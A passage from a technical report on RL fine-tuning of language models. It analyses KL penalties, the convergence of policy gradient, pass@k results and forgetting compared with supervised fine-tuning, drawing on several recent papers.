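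On Minerva, a set of technical problems, DAPO scored higher on the first attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher after 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). SFT can train a model on solutions it would almost never have sampled, which may explain its larger gains. In a separate DAPO run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, OlympiadBench pass@256 fell as training went on, from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps.

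The few gains fit the idea that RL mostly reinforces what the model already samples, but the losses need another explanation. Wu and colleagues prove that a policy on the KL floor never has a lower expected pass@k than π0, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least 1. A real loss of coverage therefore means that the policy has moved further from π0 than its reward required. However, the proof treats each question separately, while the benchmarks use questions outside the training set, where changes learned from other questions can do harm. The evaluation also excluded unlikely tokens when sampling, which could hide some rare answers that a more confident model can still produce.

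Two replies dispute the broader conclusion that RL cannot extend a model's abilities. In the ProRL paper, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that the pattern appears mainly in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that RL can add much more elsewhere. Several of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which found that 39 of the 48 questions newly solved after RL were outside mathematics, but that 113 others outside mathematics were no longer solved.

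The other reply, from Xumeng Wen and colleagues, is that pass@k counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, RL showed a clearer benefit. Their objection is strongest at very large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve almost every question within 8,192 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model reached 93.3% with that many attempts and ProRL reached 83.3%, a difference of three questions out of 30. ProRL's final answers were also much less varied, so some of the lost questions may be ones the base model had only guessed. Guessing is less likely to explain the losses on Minerva and OlympiadBench, where the models had only 256 attempts and the answers are not limited to a thousand whole numbers.

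## Does policy gradient without a penalty find the closest solution?

Many policies answer a prompt perfectly, and with β = 0 the objective gives them all the same score. Dymetman concludes that plain REINFORCE has no mechanism for preferring π\*, the perfect policy closest to π0, over a policy that repeats one correct answer. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude the opposite. Their theorem states that policy gradient, started at π0, converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent.

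Dymetman's claim is about the objective, while the theorem is about the path that training takes, which can favour one optimum even when the objective does not. Policy gradient does favour some optima over others, but the theorem's assumptions exclude ordinary training. In the three-answer example, exact policy gradient stays near the closest path for much of the way but does not end at the closest policy.

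### Policy gradient as two alternating projections

Shenfeld and colleagues describe each round of training as two projections. A projection finds the member of a set that is closest in KL to a given distribution. There are two kinds of projection because KL is not symmetric.

The I-projection (information projection) starts from the current policy π_t and finds the perfect policy closest to it in reverse KL:

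q_t = argmin KL(q‖π_t), over all q that are always correct

As with π\*, the answer is the current policy with its wrong responses removed and the rest rescaled.

The M-projection (moment projection) goes back from q_t to Π, the set of policies that the model can represent:

π_{t+1} = argmin KL(q_t‖π), over all π in Π

Only the average of −log π(y) over responses from q_t depends on π in this KL. The M-projection is therefore SFT on responses from q_t, run until the loss reaches its minimum.

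If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the policy gradient at π_t equals the gradient of this SFT objective multiplied by the success rate J. This is why SFT on filtered samples and the policy gradient gave updates in the same direction in the three-answer example. Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average update, so the equality also holds when advantages replace rewards.

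Alternating the two projections is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Shenfeld and colleagues state a convergence result for the case where Π is an exponential family. It contains the policies proportional to π0(y)·exp(θ·T(y)), where T(y) is a fixed list of features of the response and θ holds the adjustable weights. They also assume that every policy in Π gives every response nonzero probability (full support) and that Π contains at least one perfect policy. They say that under these conditions the sequence converges to the perfect policy in Π with the smallest reverse KL from π0.

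The result allows for inexact M-projections. Let ε_t be the amount by which KL(q_t‖π_{t+1}) exceeds its minimum in round t. The paper states that the limit is the same if the sum of the errors ε_t is finite.

If the model can represent any distribution, exact projections converge in one round. The first I-projection gives π\*, the M-projection returns the same distribution, and the policy ends up 0.51 nats from π0.

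### Does ordinary training meet the assumptions?

Two of the assumptions contradict each other, because a policy with full support gives some probability to wrong responses and so cannot always be correct. A softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, also gives wrong answers some probability unless the gap between scores is infinite. The natural fix is to include limits, so that a policy counts as part of the family if members of the family come arbitrarily close to it.

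With limits admitted, the conclusion can fail even when every projection is exact. The following counterexample is a calculation made here, not a result from the paper. Let π0 be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), let the first and third answers be correct, and give the model a single weight θ with features 0, 1 and 10. Its policies are then proportional to

(0.4, 0.3·exp(θ), 0.3·exp(10θ))

Such a policy becomes perfect only in two limits. As θ goes to −∞, all the probability moves to the first answer, which is 0.92 nats from π0. As θ goes to +∞, it all moves to the third, which is 1.20 nats away. An M-projection onto an exponential family matches the average value of the features. That average is 3.3 under π0 and 4.3 once the wrong answer is removed, so the first round raises θ, as does every later round. The procedure therefore converges to the third answer, which is farther from π0 than the first.

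Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form exponential families and that this may prevent exact convergence. They still regard the theorem as a principled explanation of the bias they see in practice. Their proof also covers only one prompt at a time. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that helps on one prompt changes the policy on others, and the proof does not bound those changes.

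A more basic problem is that a gradient step is not a projection. The identity shows that a policy gradient step starts in the direction of the M-projection, but the theorem assumes the step reaches it. In actual training, the policy takes a small step, the target q_t changes with the policy, and the next step is toward the new target.

When the model can come arbitrarily close to any distribution, the smallest possible KL(q_t‖π) is zero, so the resulting error equals KL(q_t‖π_{t+1}). This is at least −ln J, where J is the success rate after the step, and −ln J is at least 1 − J. The errors therefore have a finite sum only if the failure rates, 1 − J, do.

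In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyzed how fast the failure rate falls in the simplest case, a tabular softmax policy trained on the exact gradient, without sampling noise. Such a policy has one freely adjustable score per answer. They prove that the gap between the policy's expected reward and the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and that this rate can't be improved except by a constant factor. If there is one best answer and the policy starts uniform over K answers, the gap is at most 5K²/t.

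Their proof of the upper bound assumes a single best answer, but the argument about errors needs the lower bound, with several correct answers. For rewards of 0 and 1, a short calculation supplies it. The squared length of the gradient is at most 2(1 − J)². If training takes many very small steps, the failure rate after time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) is then at least

1 / (1/u + 2t)

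where u is the failure rate at the start. From u = 0.4, the failure rate is still at least 0.5% after t = 100 and 0.05% after t = 1,000. The sum of such terms grows without limit, though slowly, so ordinary policy gradient does not meet the condition on the errors.

Meeting the condition would not guarantee the closest solution either. Suppose the first step in the three-answer example lands by mistake on (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), and every later projection is exact. The first error is 1.58 nats and all the others are zero, so the total is finite. The next round gives (1/6, 5/6, 0), which is 1.58 nats from π0 instead of 0.51. Each projection uses only the current policy, not π0, so later projections don't correct an early mistake.

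### A counterexample with three answers

The three-answer example shows that policy gradient can miss the closest solution when it follows the exact gradient of a tabular softmax. The gaps in the proof don't show this by themselves, because a theorem's conclusion can be true even where its proof fails. The example is also this report's own calculation, and readers can check it by hand.

Let θA, θB and θC be the scores of the three answers, starting at ln 0.5, ln 0.1 and ln 0.4. Mei and colleagues give the gradient for each score as π(y)·(r(y) − J). With very small steps, the scores of the two correct answers grow at the rates

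dθA/dt = πA·(1 − J)

dθB/dt = πB·(1 − J)

The two rates differ only through πA and πB, which are proportional to exp(θA) and exp(θB). Multiplying the first rate by exp(−θA) and the second by exp(−θB) therefore makes them equal. It follows that the quantity

exp(−θA) − exp(−θB)

never changes during training. At the start it is 2 − 10 = −8, so it stays at −8.

This limits B's score. Since exp(−θB) can never fall below 8, exp(θB) can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.125. The gradients of the three scores sum to zero, so the sum of the scores is also fixed. For the wrong answer's probability to approach zero, θA has to grow without bound, and A's probability then approaches 1.

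| Success rate | Policy (A, B, C) | A:B | KL from π0 (nats) | Smallest possible KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | (0.500, 0.100, 0.400) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | (0.823, 0.077, 0.100) | 11 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 99% | (0.961, 0.029, 0.010) | 33 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | (0.989, 0.010, 0.001) | 102 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100% (limit) | (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The probability of answer B falls from 0.10 to 0.03 by the time the policy reaches 99% accuracy, although B is correct and always has a positive advantage. This happens because the gradient contains the factor π(y). The policy gives answer A more often than B, so A's score gets larger updates, which make A even more frequent.

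In this example the policy departs modestly from the closest path. Its KL is about 11% above the minimum at 90% success, 21% at 99% and 36% in the limit. The size of the gap depends on how unequal the probabilities of the correct answers are at the start. Suppose π0 spreads its 60% almost evenly over 60 correct answers, with one very slightly ahead, and puts the other 40% on a single wrong answer. Exact policy gradient would still end on the leading answer, about 4.6 nats from π0, when the minimum is 0.51. But at 99% success it would still be almost exactly on the closest path, because the scores of the correct answers would have risen by only about 0.07 each. Real runs stop long before the limit, so this calculation is compatible with trained models staying fairly close, but it rules out the stronger claim that policy gradient finds the closest solution.

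SFT on a fixed dataset ends closer to π0 than policy gradient does in the same setting. If a developer samples from π0 once, discards the wrong answers and trains the softmax policy to convergence on the rest, it approaches (5/6, 1/6, 0), the closest perfect policy. The two methods initially update the policy in the same direction. Their updates differ later because the SFT target stays at π\*, while the policy gradient target depends on the current policy, which has already begun to favour A.

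For a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards does not change this result. It multiplies all three rates by the same factor, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. Across prompts, the division does matter, because it gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues used the variant of GRPO that omits this division.

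Sampling adds randomness. When B's probability is 0.03, a group of 16 responses contains no B about 60% of the time. If such a group contains both right and wrong answers, A's score rises and B's doesn't change. Over many groups the average update matches the exact gradient, but in any one run the probability of a rare correct answer like B can fall relative to A's faster or slower than the table suggests.

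### Natural policy gradient stays on the closest path

The natural policy gradient, an older variant, moves in the direction that gains the most reward for a given KL between the old and new policies, rather than for a given change in the scores or weights, as ordinary gradient ascent does. It finds this direction by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F introduced earlier.

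For a tabular softmax, this multiplication cancels the factor π(y), so each score changes by the learning rate η times the answer's advantage. A and B have the same advantage at every step, so their scores rise together and the ratio between their probabilities stays at 5:1. The policy passes through (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) at 90% success and (0.825, 0.165, 0.010) at 99%. Both policies have the smallest possible KL for their success rates, and the policy converges to π\*.

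The natural gradient also converges faster. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) summarises known results for tabular policies, where the failure rate falls exponentially under the natural gradient but only as 1/t under ordinary softmax policy gradient. In the three-answer example, each natural-gradient step multiplies the odds of success by exp(η), so with η = 0.1 the success rate passes 99% after 42 steps. Because the failure rate falls exponentially, its sum over all steps is finite.

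Both algorithms are on-policy, start from the same π0 and use the same rewards, yet they end at different policies. Which solution training finds therefore depends on how the optimiser turns a gradient into a change in the weights, and not only on sampling from the current model.

Developers do not train language models with either of these idealised algorithms. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients. In the three-answer example, an extreme version that kept only the sign of each gradient would raise the scores of A and B equally, so the ratio would stay at 5:1, as it does under the natural gradient. But this result depends on the policy having a separate score for each answer. In a network, every weight affects many answers, and equal steps in the weights do not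 produce equal changes in the answers' log-probabilities.

Sharing weights also raises the more basic question of whether policy gradient reaches the highest reward at all. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* considers policies whose scores are linear functions of shared features, and notes that earlier work had left this question open for the standard softmax method, even when the features could represent the rewards exactly. A proof that training finds the closest perfect policy would first have to show that training reaches the highest reward in networks far more complicated than a linear model.

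### Why a tiny penalty differs from no penalty

An explicit penalty removes the ambiguity in the objective. For any β above zero, Dymetman shows, exactly one policy maximises the penalised reward:

π_β(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

All correct answers get the same multiplier, so A and B keep their ratio of 5:1 whatever the value of β. In the three-answer example, a β of 0.56 gives 90% success and a β of 0.24 gives 99%. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches π\*, the closest perfect policy. But if β is zero from the outset, the objective does not favour π\* over the infinitely many other perfect policies.

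For small β, the penalised objective favours π\* only very weakly. With β = 0.001, π\* has a penalised reward of 0.99949, and a policy that always gives A has 0.99931. Raising success from 60% to 100% adds over 2,000 times as much reward as the difference between these two policies. An optimiser can easily make the large gain in a way that makes the small one hard to achieve afterwards.

Dymetman's experiments show this. He used the three-token sequences described earlier, which are correct if their first and last tokens match. His policy chose the last token based only on the middle one. He computed every gradient exactly and started from a base model that was right about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them.

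He attributes the collapse to the restricted policy class, which cannot represent π\*. The restriction explains why the policy abandons six of the nine correct sequences, but not why it abandons two more. A policy is always correct if it picks the first token at random and then repeats it, and the restricted class can approximate such a policy as closely as required. With suitable probabilities for the first token, this policy is also closer to the base model than one that always gives the same sequence. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

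Dymetman also reports that when the policy class does contain π\*, exact gradient descent from the base model still collapses at small β. He attributes this to the steep gradient towards correct answers, which carries the policy close to a single answer before it gets near π\*. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse, so the result depends on the path the optimisation takes. In the three-answer calculation, the policy likewise drifts towards one answer even though it can represent the closest solution.

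Training with regularisation has stronger guarantees. Mei and colleagues prove that adding an entropy bonus to tabular softmax policy gradient improves the convergence rate from 1/t to exponential. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, so their result covers the explicit penalty in the special case where π0 is uniform. The guarantee concerns the long run and does not rule out the policy staying near a single answer for a long time when the penalty is weak. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also assumes a positive penalty coefficient in its analysis of binary rewards, so the analysis does not cover β = 0.

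### Why a limit on each update does not limit the whole run

Zhu and colleagues make the more modest claim that on-policy RL puts an "implicit KL leash" on each update. Their first proposition concerns an improved target policy proportional to q(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where q is a reference policy and R is the reward. If the target is close to the current policy and the model fits it by a full M-projection, the new policy is, to a good approximation, no farther in KL from the current policy than the target is.

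What the proposition shows depends largely on the meaning of "close" and "full". In the three-answer example, with the current policy as q, β = 10 gives a target with a success rate of 62.4% that lies only 0.0012 nats away, so the proposition is informative. With β = 0.1, the target is almost perfectly accurate but 0.51 nats away, which is no longer a small step. At β = 0, the formula for the target is undefined. For training without a penalty, Zhu and colleagues rely instead on their clipping bound, which limits the KL only between successive policies. Like the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, the first proposition replaces a gradient step with a completed projection.

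The paper's second proposition turns a limit on KL into a limit on how far the weights move. If one update changes the policy by at most K nats, the weights move by at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the smallest sensitivity of the outputs to the weights among the directions in which the update moves. With K = 0.0001 and μ = 1, the weights can move by at most about 0.014. With μ = 0.000001, they can move by up to about 14. A large network has many directions in which its weights can change with almost no effect on its outputs, so the bound is useful only if the update avoids them.

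Neither proposition covers a whole training run. Zhu and colleagues focus on how the limit on each step affects the weights, and they cite Shenfeld and colleagues, among others, for the idea that the final policy also stays close. That idea still depends on arguments like the projection theorem, with the gaps described above.

Adding up the limits on single steps gives a very weak result, because the total depends, as explained earlier, on whether the updates point in the same direction. If N updates each move the policy by K nats, and if the Fisher matrix stays roughly constant, the total is approximately

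N·K·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the directions of two updates, measured with the Fisher matrix. Take 1,000 updates of 0.0001 nats each:

| Correlation between updates | Approximate KL after 1,000 updates (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated directions) | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 (same direction) | 100 |

The approximation holds only for small changes, so the largest figures are rough at best. Even so, a correlation between updates that is too weak to notice in any single pair can multiply the final distance by ten. Updates should be somewhat correlated, because each one follows a noisy estimate of the gradient of the same reward.

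Zhu and colleagues measured a steady rise in KL in their run without a penalty, which could occur in either case. Updates in unrelated directions would produce a steady rise, but so would updates in a consistent direction that shrink as the reward improves. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to measure the correlation directly, or save the policy at several points and compare the KL over short and long stretches of training.

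Prompts that the model always answers correctly stop producing updates, but a prompt whose success rate stays near 50% keeps producing them. Those updates can move the policy farther from π0 without making it more accurate.

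## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons, RL causes less forgetting than SFT, often by a wide margin. But several of these comparisons kept a small KL penalty, and two studies from summer 2026 found substantial forgetting under RL too.

### Comparisons on one new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model that already follows instructions, on one new task at a time: mathematics questions, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. Their RL runs had no KL penalty. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

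Harder training usually improves the new task more but also causes more forgetting, so one run of each method is not enough for a fair comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old ones. For each method, they kept the runs within two points of the best available trade-off and fitted a curve to them. As accuracy on the new task rose, accuracy on the old tasks stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on the old tasks, while in chemistry and tool use the steep losses came only at higher accuracy on the new task.

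They repeated the SFT half of the chemistry experiment with 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models and found the same trade-off. They did not repeat the RL half, so the gap between the two methods could still change with model size.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They then measured the average loss in score across the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. For SFT, they used only correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. The table gives the results for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

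| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

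On MMLU and Countdown, GRPO learned at least about as much as SFT, and sometimes far more, while forgetting almost nothing. On IFEval it learned less than SFT, so milder training may explain part of why it forgot less there. These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Runs without the penalty had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

The difference also appears in ordinary conversation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended replies. After training on Countdown, it won 42.0% with GRPO and none with SFT.

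### Training on several tasks in a row

Small losses can add up when a model learns one task after another. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven sets of questions about pictures. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, trained the 3-billion-parameter version on eight tasks that were more varied, including satellite images, medical scans, mathematics and operating software interfaces.

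Both compared SFT with GRPO and two other policy-gradient methods, RLOO and ReMax, which differ from GRPO mainly in the baseline. RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses in the group. ReMax uses the reward of the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. In the table, forgetting is the average drop from a task's earlier accuracy to its accuracy at the end of the sequence.

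| Study | Method | Forgetting (points) | Final average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | SFT | 10.4 | 54.0 |
| | GRPO | 2.3 | 60.0 |
| | RLOO | 2.1 | 59.6 |
| | ReMax | 3.8 | 53.9 |
| *Taming the Implicit* | SFT | 10.5 | 60.1 |
| | GRPO | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| | RLOO | 6.5 | 56.1 |
| | ReMax | 12.7 | 53.0 |

In the first study, GRPO came close to the 62.9% that SFT reached when trained on all seven tasks at once. GRPO also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 48.3%, while SFT lowered it to 30.6%. In a text-only test, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned school mathematics and then medical questions, SFT caused 10.4 points of forgetting and GRPO caused 1.8.

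The second study is less favourable to RL. GRPO and RLOO still forgot less than SFT, but ReMax forgot more. SFT also finished with the highest accuracy of the four because it had learned much more. This kind of measure favours RL, since a method that learns little has little to forget. The first study has a milder form of the same problem. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%.

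Both studies used a KL penalty with β = 0.01. When Lai and colleagues removed it from GRPO, final accuracy was almost the same, at 59.5%, but training became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. Accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering, but rose when it answered without reasoning. Their result is therefore weaker evidence for RL without the penalty than the main comparison suggests.

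Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object to Lai and colleagues' choice of tasks. The datasets came out two to seven years before the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining, which would make the tasks easy to retain. Luo and colleagues assembled five tasks from datasets released in 2025, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts, on which the model scored poorly before training on them. When trained on these tasks in sequence, the model forgot substantially under both RL and SFT.

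Their selection removes one bias but may add another, since tasks that a model does badly at require a larger change. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a small simulation that used bell curves to represent the old and new tasks. RL kept the old curve intact when the new target was near, but began to lose it as they moved the target away. Results from robot models are more favourable to RL. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, learn tasks in sequence through RL, and far more when they learn through SFT.

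### Could the data, the learning rate or the benchmarks explain the gap?

SFT has to change the model enough to fit its training data, and a teacher's solutions differ from the model's own in much besides correctness. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows how these differences can cause forgetting in a simple classifier. Each class contains several equally correct labels, and the demonstrations favour some of them. As the classifier learns that preference, the boundary between classes moves, and the classifier starts to get old cases wrong even though every demonstration was correct. Exact policy gradient avoids the problem if the model starts with no preference among the correct labels. If it starts with one, policy gradient can magnify it, as in the three-answer example.

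Lai and colleagues' results include a likely example of damage from the data. Their model initially scored 37.7% on a set of geometry problems. After SFT on all seven tasks at once, the score fell to 18.1%, even though the training data included those problems. No later task could have overwritten the skill, since the model learned all seven together. GRPO reached only 23.8% when the model had to answer without reasoning first. Geometry evidently needs written reasoning, and SFT on the datasets' reference answers may have taught the model to skip it.

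Training on text from another author can't fully explain why SFT causes forgetting, however. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct responses that the starting model had written, which they call Self-SFT. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU this way, its performance on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points when they used the larger model's responses. Sampling the data from π0 therefore doesn't ensure that the trained model stays near it, at least with a high learning rate and two passes over a fixed dataset.

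Developers can also reduce forgetting in SFT. Lai and colleagues mixed 25% old data into a three-task sequence and cut forgetting from 4.4 to 2.8 points, though training with GRPO caused only 0.4 points of forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a stand-in for the earlier training data with a weak KL penalty. The model learned the new material as well as under standard SFT and forgot less than a seventh as much. The large losses in these comparisons come from plain SFT, which is a weak baseline for preserving old skills.

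Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL, so SFT could change each weight about ten times as far in a step, which is a serious problem for their comparison. The other two main comparisons do not share this flaw. Chen and colleagues list a single learning rate for each model size. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges, 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL. Their settings also gave RL at least as many optimiser steps as SFT, if each pass over a batch of responses counts as one step. They allowed 80 combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for RL, which made a good trade-off more likely to turn up for SFT.

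A lower learning rate reduces forgetting under SFT, but it also lowers accuracy on the new task. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate for Self-SFT from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy, even after ten passes over the data.

A model can score lower on a benchmark because it has learned to answer everything in the format of its last task, even if it still has the ability being tested. The SFT run in *Taming the Implicit* shows how large this effect can be. After the model had trained on mathematics and logic, its accuracy on earlier tasks was on average 39.4 points below its former level. After the next and last task, operating software interfaces, the gap was 10.5 points. Training on software interfaces is very unlikely to have retaught earlier skills such as reading medical scans, so the model had probably kept most of the ability it seemed to have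 lost.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on science questions with SFT, and the resulting model was then trained with RL without a KL penalty. The RL model did better on old tasks than the SFT model it started from, so RL had restored some of what SFT seemed to have destroyed. More of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered in the original model also mattered in the RL model than in the SFT model.

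Some of the damage from SFT goes beyond format, since SFT also changed how Shenfeld and colleagues' model represented Wikipedia text. SFT data and scoring explain part of the gap in forgetting, and in one study the learning rate does too. But RL still forgets less in the comparisons that best control for these factors, all of which used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

### Does KL on the new task predict forgetting?

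Shenfeld and colleagues also proposed a law in which the forward KL between the starting and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. If they are right, a developer can estimate forgetting without testing any old skills.

Testing the idea required hundreds of runs, so the experiments used ParityMNIST, the small digit task mentioned earlier. A network with two hidden layers is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network was first trained on this task and on recognising items of clothing, with 500 images for each. It was then trained on the digits alone, and its accuracy on clothing was used to measure forgetting.

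In this design, the SFT labels can vary and still all be correct. One dataset labels all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1. Another splits the even digits equally between the labels 0 and 4, and the odd digits between 1 and 5. Suppose the starting network spreads its probability equally over the five right answers. A network that copies the first dataset then has a reverse KL of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from the starting network, and one that copies the second has 0.92 nats. RL rewards any right answer, so it doesn't have to move the network at all.

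Across about 500 runs for each method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL, regardless of which method or dataset had produced the network. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, which is the source of the 96% figure given earlier. Reverse KL fit nearly as well, but the measures of weight change did not. For the language models, a quadratic in forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

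A good fit between KL and forgetting does not show that KL causes forgetting, because longer or more aggressive training would increase both. Two further tests on the toy task address this. The first used SFT labels constructed to keep the network as close as possible to its start while making it always correct. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. The second test examined single updates and found that those with a larger KL on the digits tended to point more towards worse performance on clothing. The first test is stronger because it changed the target while keeping the training method the same.

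The law concerns forward KL, whereas the projection theorem in the same paper concerns reverse KL. For the closest policy the direction makes no difference: at a given success rate below 100%, the policy that keeps π0's proportions among the correct answers, and among the wrong ones, minimises both. But the two distances grow very differently. For the three-answer example, the values along this closest path are:

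| Success rate | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| 100% | 0.51 | infinite |

Forward KL grows without limit here but forgetting can't, so the law can hold only over a limited range of KL. The theorem would not explain the law even if its proof were complete, because a small reverse KL does not guarantee a small forward KL. Infinite forward KL is also a problem for the ideal labels, which Shenfeld and colleagues define as the always-correct labels with the smallest forward KL from the start. If the network ever errs, that KL is infinite for every candidate. Leaving the wrong labels out of the sum fixes this and gives π\*, the starting distribution with its errors removed.

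### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smallest models. They estimated forward KL using 100 prompts from the task each model was trained on, and compared it with the average loss on other tasks.

| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT: loss, KL | SFT: loss, KL | GRPO: loss, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
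| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

GRPO has both the smallest KL and the smallest loss in all six rows, as the law predicts. Between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows, contrary to the law. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and loss is 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variance in loss.

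That last figure makes the law look slightly worse than it is, because it mixes tasks on which KL has very different scales. The Llama model moved by a KL of 70.6 on Countdown under GRPO and lost nothing, while the Qwen model moved by 3.0 on MMLU under Self-SFT and lost 14 points. A developer could use KL to compare two runs on the same task, but could not predict the damage from KL alone. The reversals within a task are stronger evidence against the law, though some are small and each comes from only two runs.

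*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested for the same relation in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that were learning new facts. On one dataset, a larger KL came with more forgetting in mathematics and instruction following. On another, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation uses only six runs, so a value below about 0.8 could easily be due to chance. These results neither confirm nor refute the law, but they give no reason to expect an R² of 0.96 outside the toy task.

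Luo and colleagues explain why the prediction might fail. What matters for an old task is how far the model has moved on that task's prompts, and for this they prove a guarantee. If K is the forward KL per response on the old prompts, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the average reward on the old task can change by at most

√(K/2)

With K = 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. With K = 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. KL on the new prompts does not by itself limit the drop. It can substitute for KL on the old prompts only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough for the model to change in the same way on both.

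Even KL measured on the old prompts does not reliably predict which model will forget less. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on their retention benchmarks and found that their RL model had moved further from the original than their SFT model, yet retained more. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits how large the loss can be. Their result comes from one model and one training task.

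### How safety behaviour changes with KL

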